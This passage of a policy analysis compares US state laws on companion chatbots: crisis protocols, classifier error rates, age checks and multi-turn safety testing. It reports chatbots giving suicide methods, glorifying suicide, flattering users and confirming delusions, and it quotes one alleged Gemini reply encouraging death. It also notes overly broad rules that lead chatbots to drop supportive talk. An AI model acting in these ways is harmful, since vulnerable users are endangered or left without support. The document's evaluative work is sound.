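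The table compares six sets of requirements. New York's wording comes from the State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and Georgia's from the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*. The rest comes from GovBuddy, the Oregon Legislative Assembly and the Washington State Legislature.

| Law | Detection | Referral | Limit on the chatbot's replies | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Reasonable efforts | Crisis services such as 988 | None stated | None |
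| California, SB 243 | Implied | Hotline or crisis text line | No suicide or self-harm content | None |
| Washington | Reasonable methods | Hotline or crisis text line | Nothing that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it | None |
| Oregon | Evidence-based methods | 988, or a youth line for users under 25 | Nothing that encourages suicide or self-harm | Further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
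| Georgia | Reasonable methods | 988 or a similar service | Nothing that encourages, instructs or normalizes | Escalation after repeated or severe signs |
| California, Adam's Law (children) | Implied | Prompt referral within the service | Reduce the risk of statements that promote suicide or self-harm | Notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline if the threat is imminent |

Colorado requires a protocol for messages about suicide and self-harm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Tobey and colleagues say the protocol must include escalation, as in Oregon and Georgia.

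Small differences in how the laws limit replies could determine whether they cover a neutral, factual answer to a user's question about a suicide method. Washington's clause covers such an answer as a description of how to commit self-harm, and Georgia's covers it as instruction. Oregon's clause prohibits only content that "encourages" suicide or self-harm, so an operator could argue that a neutral answer is allowed. In New York, an operator that displays the 988 number and then lets the model discuss methods with an adult has done both things the clause lists, although the state could argue that the operator has not "addressed" the danger.

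California's wording, by contrast, is too broad. A protocol against all "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" could cover a supportive conversation about why someone wants to die. A cautious operator might train its chatbot to drop the subject and give the user only a crisis line number.

Limiting access to lethal means is one of the best-supported ways to prevent suicide, partly because many suicidal crises pass. A chatbot can make those means easier to use, even though it does not supply them. This is a good reason to restrict chatbots from giving instructions as well as encouragement.

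Oregon has the clearest rule on what happens after a referral. Operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further, though the law does not specify the intervention. Lawyers disagree about whether California has a comparable standard. Mayer Brown groups California with Oregon, while Tobey and colleagues name only Hawaii as even indirectly similar. The disagreement probably comes from the reporting section of California's SB 243, which requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. The law's protocol clause has no such standard.

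### When the threat is imminent

From July 2027, Adam's Law will also require an operator to take at least one of two actions if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child it is doing so, unless notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm. It can also offer the child a direct connection to 988 or another helpline.

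An operator can comply by displaying a call button, without contacting the parents. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family find out what happened but comes too late to protect the child.

A parent can stay with the child or remove dangerous objects from the house, which a hotline counselor can't do. But a child who expects the chatbot to tell a parent may stop confiding in it, and the law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified.

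*AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an April hearing, describes a bill that proposed a stronger response for users of all ages. After a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to give a warning and a referral. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The pause was intended to interrupt rumination and encourage the user to seek human support.

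A pause would stop a harmful conversation immediately, whatever had gone wrong with the model. It would also cut off a supportive one, possibly in the middle of the night, and someone who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is awake might not call a hotline instead. The committee's summary mentions no deadline for the review.

### Explicit and indirect signs

A simple keyword filter would catch an explicit sign such as "I want to kill myself." Indirect signs are harder to catch. Clinicians look for hopelessness, withdrawal from other people, a feeling of being trapped, recklessness, heavier drinking and sudden changes of mood. Most people who show any one of these signs are not suicidal, so a classifier has to assess how several signs fit together over a conversation.

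People can also discuss suicide without using the word. A lawsuit summarized by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concerns Jonathan Gavalas, who died at 36 in October 2025 after forming a delusional relationship with Google's Gemini. Gemini allegedly told him, "You are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive." A user who adopts this language could describe a suicide plan that a keyword filter would miss. AB 1988 therefore called for analyzing context as well as keywords.

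New York's Article 47 gives operators less guidance. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law does not define an "expression" of self-harm. A message such as "everyone would be better off without me" should count, but a question about who will look after the user's dog is a less clear case.

Language models have the same difficulty. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026), a peer-reviewed evaluation in JMIR Mental Health, found that models were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis explicitly but less so when the signs were indirect or ambiguous. It also found that models relied on formulaic replies that often did not fit the user's situation.

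### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. Accuracy here includes both sensitivity, the share of at-risk users the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of other users it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks one million users in a week. If 0.15% of them are at risk, as OpenAI's estimate of explicit suicidal planning or intent suggests, that is 1,500 people. The classifier flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About one in eight of the 11,410 alerts is correct.

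The table compares this result with what might happen at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Sensitivity and specificity | At-risk users missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 99% | 75 | 9,985 | 1 in 8 |
| 99% and 95% (lower threshold) | 15 | 49,925 | 1 in 35 |
| 80% and 99.9% (higher threshold) | 300 | 999 | Just over half |

The best threshold depends on what an alert triggers. A false alert that displays a hotline number wastes a few seconds, so a low threshold makes sense. If the operator notified a parent after every alert at the first setting in the table, it would unnecessarily alarm about seven families for each one it correctly warned. An operator should use different thresholds for different responses, and Adam's Law allows this by reserving parental notice for threats that are credible and imminent.

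Repeated signs are more informative, which is a good argument for escalating when they appear. If the same classifier rechecked all the flagged users and its errors were independent, it would flag about 1,354 people at risk and only 100 others, so 93% of second alerts would be correct. In practice the share would be lower, because a novelist or a grieving widow who set off the first alert is likely to set off the second for the same reason.

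If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 1,454 cases in this example, an operator would need about six full-time reviewers for every million weekly users. A large company could afford that, but repeated false alarms would mean hiring more reviewers.

These figures assume one decision per user per week. A classifier that checks every message has many more chances to be wrong. With 99% specificity per message and independent errors, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alert. To measure a classifier's accuracy, an operator would have to have clinicians review both flagged and unflagged conversations.

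### How chatbots respond as a crisis develops

Clinicians distinguish suicidal ideation, thinking about suicide without a specific plan, from planning, when the person has chosen a method, means or time. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, the October 2026 evaluation from Singapore, tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants at both stages. A language model played six suicidal users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

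GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then labeled each reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as giving instructions, validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones, such as providing crisis resources. Each harmful behavior counted as a red flag, and one reply could have several. The table shows the products for which the researchers reported separate averages at both stages.

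| Product | Red flags per conversation, ideation | Red flags per conversation, planning | Conversations with five or more red flags, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 16.7% |

GPT-5.5 became safer when the danger became explicit, while the companion apps and Grok became more harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved at the planning stage, though 35.8% of its conversations had five or more red flags. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 10%, but 46.7% of its conversations had at least one red flag.

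The kind of harm also changed at the planning stage, when a protocol is most needed. Companion apps gave fewer replies that shamed the user and more that glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting or provided methods. At least one of these last three behaviors appeared in 170 of their 240 planning conversations.

In about two-thirds of its conversations overall, Grok recognized the crisis and still replied harmfully several times. It fully recognized the danger in every ideation conversation, yet 65% of them had five or more red flags. At the planning stage, it fully recognized the danger in 70% of conversations, and all of them had five or more red flags. A law that requires only detection would not address this failure.

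Companion apps provided far fewer crisis referrals than general assistants (5.4% coverage compared with 82.9%). This does not prove that the companies broke American law. The researchers tested the products in a Singaporean setting between May and July 2026, and an operator might show legally required notices only to users in certain states. The transcripts might also not include notices that appeared outside the chat.

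The large gap between the safest and most harmful products is more reliable than the exact scores. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviors, but their review did not test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the transcripts. GPT-5.4 might also have favored GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. The behavior that increased most on companion apps was taking the place of professional care. Only four of the six experts had accepted the definition of that behavior before the team revised it.

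The researchers also found that full recognition on Character.AI fell from 62–88% of conversations at ideation, depending on the character, to 17–28% at planning. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because missing a single message about planning or action ruled out full recognition, and such messages are more common at the planning stage. Claude's score also fell, from 100% to 76.7%, although it gave few harmful replies.

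Peer-reviewed work suggests that a language model can be a useful judge if researchers check its judgments against people's. In a 2026 validation study of VERA-MH, another test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, Bentley and colleagues found that their automated judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The Singapore team could strengthen its results with a similar comparison.

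In an earlier peer-reviewed study of single questions, published in Psychiatric Services, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish levels of risk. Companies have since replaced those models, but the results show why testing only the most obvious questions would give too favorable a picture.

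### Do people act on a hotline notice?

A referral can help only if the user follows it. Some of the best evidence comes from Koko, an app where people support each other through emotional problems. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Those who didn't use them commonly said that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense.

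The researchers then randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was putting them off crisis services and responded to it. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, people who had received this exchange were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. Only 41.3% answered, so the true effect could be different. The experiment still suggests that a referral works better when it responds to the user's reluctance, which a chatbot could do more easily than a fixed banner.

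People who do contact a crisis line often feel better afterwards. Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centers and found that their suicidal feelings decreased during the call. Among the 380 callers reached again within about three weeks, hopelessness and psychological pain had decreased further. In later research on the national lifeline's online chat, just under half of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal at the end.

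Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who did not contact the service. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better anyway. Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on crisis lines and found that most studies had a high risk of bias and that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking. Crisis lines probably help many callers in the short term, but it is much less certain how many deaths they prevent.

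A hotline notice could be worth showing even if few users act on it. Suppose 1,000 suicidal users see the number, 50 contact the service, and contacting it makes half of those feel less suicidal. The notice would have helped 25 people and cost almost nothing to show. Lines for Life, an Oregon nonprofit that supported the state's law, makes a stronger claim in *Session Ends, Advocacy Continues* (2026): "We know that intervention works." That claim is better supported for a conversation with a trained counselor than for a notice that the user may ignore.

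Referrals also do not reach everyone who might want them. Healthier Colorado (2026), which campaigned for Colorado's law, cites a nationally representative study in JAMA Network Open of young people who had asked AI for mental health advice. More than 40% said the chatbot had never directed them to professional help or crisis resources. Many of them may have asked about ordinary problems such as exam stress, so this figure does not measure how often crisis protocols fail.

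The main objection to referrals is that operators can use them to end their involvement. A suicidal person who just wants to chat may take a standard hotline message as a rejection and leave, or learn to avoid the words that trigger it. The Singapore researchers describe a better response, in which one general assistant made the referral part of the conversation rather than a replacement for it. The assistant acknowledged the danger, asked about the user's immediate intentions, gave local crisis resources and drew on the user's concern for family.

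A referral can also appear alongside dangerous replies. In the Singapore test, the general assistants' referral coverage was 82.9%, but at least 53% of their conversations contained a red flag. If these figures are shares of the same conversations, at least a third contained both a referral and a red flag. Such a conversation might look like a success under a law that requires only a notice.

### Delusions, eating disorders and violence

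A protocol that starts when a user mentions suicide or self-harm will miss many other emergencies. A person in a manic episode may say they have never felt better, and someone with a delusion may write only about mathematics or surveillance. Tobey and colleagues report that several states extend their protocols to severe emotional crises, violence to others or eating disorders, but the details differ by state.

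Washington requires operators to detect eating disorders as a form of self-harm. Georgia covers eating disorders only where they involve self-harm, a condition that an operator might interpret more narrowly. California's Adam's Law restricts chatbots from encouraging disordered eating in children, but its crisis protocol does not mention it. A California operator could therefore have to stop its chatbot from recommending a dangerous diet to a child, but not have to refer a child already on one to crisis services.

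The Georgia General Assembly also included "significant physical injury due to threats of violence" in its definition of severe harm. The phrase does not make clear whether the user must make the threat or receive it. New York considered a clearer rule in a version of its companion bill published by the State Senate, which would have covered possible physical or financial harm to others. The enacted Article 47 covers only suicide and self-harm.

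A hotline referral is also a weak response to a planned attack. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the police, according to the California committee's analysis of AB 1988. The company later discovered she had opened another account. Detection had worked, and the difficult part was deciding what to do next. None of the protocol clauses in the table of laws mentions the police.

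Delusions and mania receive the least attention, and none of those clauses mentions them. Washington's statement of purpose refers to users in "emotional crisis", but the duty covers only suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Georgia comes closest by requiring a protocol for severe harm "or related emotional crises", but its instructions on detection mention only severe harm and self-harm related to eating disorders.

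Adding delusions to every protocol would produce many false alerts. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, only one alert in 16 would be correct from a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Real accuracy would probably be lower, because the classifier would have to distinguish delusions from unusual but reasonable ideas, religious beliefs and science fiction plots.

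Models also often fail to intervene on their own. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models in simulated conversations with users who were becoming delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that operators cannot assume a suicide protocol will also work for delusions.

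The 988 line takes calls about any mental health crisis, but someone convinced they have made a great discovery sees no reason to call. For such users, the most useful step is to stop the model from confirming the belief. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed that his mother was spying on him. The alleged reply would still have confirmed his belief if it had included a hotline number.

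## Who is left out when protections depend on age?

State chatbot laws do little for adults whose chatbots flatter them, claim to have feelings or confirm a delusion. The rules that most directly address these failures protect only minors, although everyone in the best-known delusion cases was an adult. Some minors also go unprotected, because operators owe them the stricter protections only if they know, have reason to know or check that a user is under 18, and each approach misses some children.

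### What adults get in California and New York

By July 2027, when both states' new laws fully apply, an adult's protection will depend partly on whether the operator has checked their age. The California column in the table shows the protections that apply when the operator has done so.

| Protection | Adult in California | Adult in New York, age confirmed | Adult in New York, age not confirmed |
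|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every three hours, if Article 47 covers the product | Same |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | If Article 47 covers the product | Same, plus a ban on outputs that promote or facilitate suicide |
| Limits on flattery, claimed emotions and simulated relationships | None | None | Yes |
| Limits on memory | None | None | Yes, for health and personal matters |
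| Limits on time | None | None | None |

New Yorkers therefore lose protections when they prove that they are adults. Some will want to prove it because the restricted version can't offer opinions or remember last week's doctor's appointment. But a confirmed adult who uses a general assistant may have no protection under either New York law, because Article 47 covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, and Article 48's bans no longer apply once a user passes the age check.

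The other states' laws add little for adults except Washington's restriction on chatbots claiming to be human and the escalation steps in Oregon, Georgia and Colorado. Colorado's limits on emotional dependence and role-play protect minors, while its suicide-prevention resources go to all users, according to a legislative press release on Capitol Releases.

### Knowing, suspecting or checking

California's SB 243 gives extra protection only to users whom the operator knows are minors. This standard, actual knowledge, rewards companies for not asking.

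Tobey and colleagues report that most states also cover users whom the operator has reason to know are minors. If a user mentions a tenth-grade chemistry test and asks how to hide the app from their parents, the operator could say it did not actually know the user's age, but it would have more trouble denying that it had reason to know. It is less clear whether a company has reason to know something that its model has processed but no employee has read.

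A duty to check age removes the advantage operators gain from not knowing how old their users are. Adam's Law, New York's Article 48 and Colorado's law all impose this duty. Georgia requires a check only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features.

If a California operator gives everyone the children's protections instead of checking ages, adults will also start with no persistent memory and a two-hour daily limit. In GovBuddy's text, the operator cannot change these settings until it actually knows that a user is an adult. The duty to check ages or protect everyone has no delayed start, so it begins in January 2027, six months before the protections do.

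### California: an age typed into a phone

For chatbot apps, California relies on an age signal from the device. From January 2027, operating systems must prompt whoever sets up a phone or computer to enter the main user's age or birth date. The system then sends apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. App developers must request this signal, and once they receive it, the law treats them as knowing the user's age range.

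Nobody has to verify the age, as Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out. Under the law, an adult or a parent is supposed to enter it, but a 15-year-old setting up a new phone can type a false birth date. A child who borrows a parent's tablet will also look like an adult, because the age signal describes the device's main user. The amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), protects developers who act in good faith from liability for a wrong signal.

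Developers may not ignore "clear and convincing" internal information that the age signal is wrong. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, because users often mention their age. Under the new law, a stored note like the one ChatGPT allegedly had of Adam Raine's age might require an operator to treat a user as a minor even if the phone's signal indicated an adult. But the statute's examples mostly concern ages supplied by an account holder, so a company could argue that a remark in a chat is not enough.

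Someone who uses only a web browser may have no age signal. For these users, operators must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's draft rules would accept facial analysis, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own statement. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026) reports that the rules were still a draft on 24 November. If they take effect in this form, a false birth date will let a teenager pass as an adult when the phone passes it on, but not when the teenager types it into a website.

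### New York and Colorado: proof and estimates

New York's Article 48 does not accept a user's own claim to be an adult. It adopts the methods permitted under the state's rules for social media feeds, which take effect on 25 January 2027. Because Article 48 takes effect on 1 January, its interim rules appear to apply for the first 24 days. The New York State Senate's text of those interim rules requires a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either does not require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

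The permanent rules allow three kinds of age check, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Age estimation analyzes a physical or behavioral characteristic, such as a face in a selfie. Age inference uses other verified information, such as platform activity or an email address's history. Age verification uses identification or official records. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year.

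These rules give users less choice than the interim ones. According to *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (Winecoff, 2026), the rules generally do not require operators to offer several methods, although an operator that accepts government identification must usually offer an alternative.

From January 2027, Colorado will require operators to estimate, rather than prove, the ages of account holders and other users by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The extra duties apply once the operator knows that someone is a minor. If its software calculates a 60% chance that a user is 16, the operator could still argue that it doesn't know the user is a minor. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California law.

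### How often will age checks be wrong?

Age estimates from faces are least useful close to 18, where they matter most under the law. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best of six programs it tested misjudged people's ages by 3.1 years on average in a large set of visa photographs. Newer programs may do better, especially with good selfies.

An operator can block more minors by accepting only people who look well over 18, but it then turns away more adults. The table shows the effect of two cutoffs, assuming that age estimates are off by 3.1 years on average and that the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

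| Lowest estimated age accepted as adult | 17-year-olds accepted as adults | 18-year-olds treated as minors | 25-year-olds treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 45% | 45% | 3% |
| 22 | 12% | 82% | 18% |

New York allows an age-check method to misclassify up to 15% of 17-year-olds and 8% of 16-year-olds as adults, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. The limit falls to 2% at ages 14 and 15, 1% from 8 to 13, and 0.1% for younger children. These are legal limits, not measured error rates. At the limit, 150 of every 1,000 17-year-olds who complete a check would get the adult version of the chatbot.

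Winecoff objects that New York sets no similar limit on how many adults a check can mistake for minors, which encourages companies to choose methods that reject many adults. Companies need only measure this error and let people appeal. Under the social media rules, they must answer an appeal or ask for more information within ten business days. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a more restricted chatbot, while a minor mistaken for an adult loses nearly all the protections the law was written to provide.

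The error ceilings exclude inconclusive results, so an operator can send a borderline case to a second method without counting an error. But if every method the operator offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor, it may presume the user is an adult. A teenager who looks about 20 and has an old email address could therefore be treated as an adult.

Teenagers can also trick age checks. Press reports from July 2025 described British users who passed Discord's face scan by pointing their phones at a realistic video game character. New York's rules require age-check methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success and the operator didn't limit attempts, a teenager would have about an even chance of getting through in 35 tries. A trick that works can spread to thousands of others within days.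 Software tests also wouldn't detect cases where an older sibling completes the check and hands back the phone.

### What companies did on their own

Two large companies separated minors from adults before the new laws required it. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting it to two hours a day. It kept more structured activities for them, such as creating stories. Adam's Law exempts operators that keep children out. Whether Character.AI qualifies could depend on whether any feature it still offers minors is a companion chatbot.

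OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signs such as how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active and what age they have given. ChatGPT applies extra protections to accounts that appear to belong to minors, and adults misclassified as minors can confirm their age, for instance with a selfie. OpenAI was still pointing to its age-specific protections in October, when eight states sued it. A system like this could qualify as age inference under New York's rules, but only after outside testing and certification.

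Age checks can also lead companies to loosen restrictions for adults. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults, but the company later postponed them.

### How old are the people in the documented cases?

The table gives the ages of people in the main lawsuits and press reports about chatbots. Two men, aged 36 and 56, appear in both rows because they died after developing delusions.

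| Type of case | Under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Death after chatbot use | 14, 15, 16, 17 | 23, 26, 36, 48, 56 |
| Delusional beliefs | None | 30, 36, 42, 48, 56 |

A minors-only law would have missed five of the nine deaths and all five delusion cases, even with perfect age checks. These cases show that serious harm also happens to adults, but the list is too small to establish which group is at greater risk, and it isn't a random sample.

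If minors made up a tenth of users, four deaths among minors and five among adults would mean that the rate for minors was about seven times as high. But the same numbers would appear if the risk were equal and a minor's death were seven times as likely to lead to a lawsuit or a news story. Minors' deaths are likely to get some extra attention, because parents may have access to a child's phone, and lawyers, reporters and legislators take more interest when a child dies. In the general population, suicide is more common among adults than among children.

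The lack of minors in the second row is weak evidence too. If a tenth of the people at risk were minors, five cases chosen at random would include no minors about 59% of the time. Cases in younger children would also be rare because psychotic illness usually begins in the late teens or later. News reports may also undercount minors, since lawyers and families often keep a living child's identity private, while adults can agree to be named.

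Experiments are a better guide to whether the mechanisms affect adults. The main trials of sycophantic advice, relationship-seeking chatbots and manipulative goodbyes all used adults, and the mechanisms clearly affected them. Legislators have restricted these behaviors toward minors, but most of the direct evidence that they change people's feelings or conduct comes from adults.

### The case for protecting minors first

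Teenagers are still forming their identities and learning how to handle conflict, so a companion chatbot that always agrees could affect them more deeply than adults. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that chatbots emotionally manipulate users of any age but have a greater effect on teenagers and children. This is plausible, but without trials comparing teenagers with adults, the argument rests mostly on general research on adolescence.

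Courts also accept more regulation for children than for adults, so a law limited to minors is more likely to survive a challenge. This gives legislators who want some protection in force soon a practical reason to start with minors.

Adults also have a right to choose their own company. The state does not usually stop them from enjoying a flattering friend, a romantic novel or a fortune teller. A widower who knows that his companion is software may reasonably prefer its simulated affection to being alone. Banning simulated romance for everyone would take that choice from him because some other users come to harm.

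The argument is strong for romance and role-play, which adults can recognize and ask for. It is much weaker for sycophancy, because people can hardly choose it knowingly if a sycophantic chatbot seems as objective as any other, as it did in the Stanford experiments. It is weaker still for a person in a psychotic episode, whose illness has already impaired their judgment. Respect for adults' choices is no good reason to let a chatbot supply suicide methods to a 19-year-old but not to a 17-year-old.

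Legislators could therefore let adults choose a chatbot's personality and still require safer conduct toward anyone in a crisis. They could also make low sycophancy the default and let adults turn it off. An operator that already has to build a low-sycophancy version for minors would need little extra work to offer it to adults.

A vulnerable user can also lose the protections overnight on turning 18, perhaps in the middle of a long relationship with a chatbot. Oregon's crisis protocol is more gradual in one respect, since it offers a youth line to users under 25.

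### The privacy cost of checking everyone

Adults who gain nothing from a children's law still have to prove their age to keep an unrestricted chatbot. The check can put them at risk if a company keeps their documents. Kelley Drye cites a breach at Discord that exposed 70,000 photo IDs. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* reports that in September 2026 a seller on the dark web claimed to have more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses, which the security site KrebsOnSecurity traced to IDScan. IDScan scans licenses at counters for businesses such as car rental companies, so this was not a breach of online age checks, but it shows how much damage one store of identity documents can do.

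The risk is greater with a chatbot because people tell it things they would not post on social media. A leak that linked a driver's license to a year of conversations about an affair or an illness could do more harm than a leak of the license alone.

Article 48 allows operators to use age-check information only to check age and requires them to delete it immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it. New York's social media rules require companies to keep a record of each check's date, method and result for five years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers these records a risk and also opposes California's age-signal law. Cryptographic methods could reduce the risk by proving that someone is an adult without revealing a name or birth date, but New York does not require companies to offer them.

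Fewer checks would also help. In *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), the privacy group EPIC proposed that social media companies turn off restricted features by default and check only the people who ask to turn them on. Article 48 lets chatbot operators do the same. People would then need a check for a romantic companion but not for help with a spreadsheet, so those who have to identify themselves would be the ones with the most sensitive conversations.

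### What teenagers may lose

Adam's Law gives operators a reason to exclude minors, but some teenagers value their chatbot companions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The posters described comfort, a place to explore their identity and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described dependence, trouble at school and companions that turned romantic or sexual against their wishes.

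The study can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, then used a language model to classify from the text whether each writer was likely to be 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

Some users were distressed when a platform changed or stopped working, and knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. A sudden ban could therefore hurt the most attached teenagers, at least for a while. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend technical and emotional support to help users leave. This could include advance notice and a copy of past conversations. Adam's Law does not require operators to provide either when they exclude minors.

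## Can rules about a chatbot's behaviour be written, tested and enforced?

Researchers can test how a chatbot behaves over a whole conversation, and their tests already separate safer models from more dangerous ones. But the failure rate depends heavily on who plays the user, and no state has set a maximum acceptable rate. Most rules on flattery, claimed emotions and simulated relationships take effect in 2027, so courts have yet to interpret them.

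### From notices to tendencies

An official can open an account to check whether a chatbot displays a required notice, then continue the conversation for three hours to check whether a reminder appears. To test a crisis protocol, she can type that she wants to die and check whether the reply includes a hotline number. Each check has a yes-or-no answer that a screenshot can record.

Sycophancy is a tendency, so a single reply rarely shows whether a chatbot has broken a rule against it. Praise for a student's essay, for example, may be deserved. A tester could instead describe the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells each person they were entirely right, it has misled at least one of them. Because replies vary from one try to the next, the tester would need many such pairs and a limit on how many the operator may fail, but the statutes set no such limit.

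Early legislators also faced political resistance to stronger rules. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, illegal activity or sexual interactions. Newsom wrote that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law.

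The committee described the April version of that bill as covering "overly sycophantic responses", while the signed law restricts excessive praise or flattery. Praise is easier to recognize in a transcript than sycophancy, but the new wording covers less of the behavior that worries researchers.

### How to test a whole conversation

A multi-turn evaluation scores a model over a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Researchers usually have one language model play the user, following a written description of a person and a risky situation. The chatbot answers without being told that it is being tested. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and labels it against written definitions of harm. People label a sample of the same transcripts to check the judge's labels.

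Simulated users let researchers run thousands of dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. They also let researchers test every chatbot with the same kind of user, which is not possible with records of real conversations.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combined a user, a companion character suited to that user and a scenario meant to draw out one harmful behavior. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and pressed for the behavior, while the tested model was given only its character description and the conversation. The team ran every setting on each model at four conversation lengths, from one turn to seven. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each conversation contained the harmful behavior.

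| Model | Unsafe conversations, 1 turn | 3 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 28.1% |

A regulator who tested only one turn would have rated MiniMax-M3 safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but at seven turns MiniMax-M3 failed more than twice as often. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, only 16% did so in the first reply, and 44% did so after the third.

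A model has more chances to fail in a longer conversation, so the rise does not show that safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply, far more than the 28% that Liao and colleagues found. Either way, a regulator that relies on short tests would miss most of the failures.

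### Testing the apps that people use

Liao and colleagues tested models directly, without the filters and instructions that a company adds to its app, whereas Juneja and Lomidze tested the apps themselves. They wrote nine personas to represent people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and men from the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist reviewed the personas. Each persona first exchanged 40 ordinary messages with Replika, since companion apps can behave differently once they have a history with a user. The persona then went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Another program scored each message before it was sent and returned it for rewriting if it did not sound like the persona.

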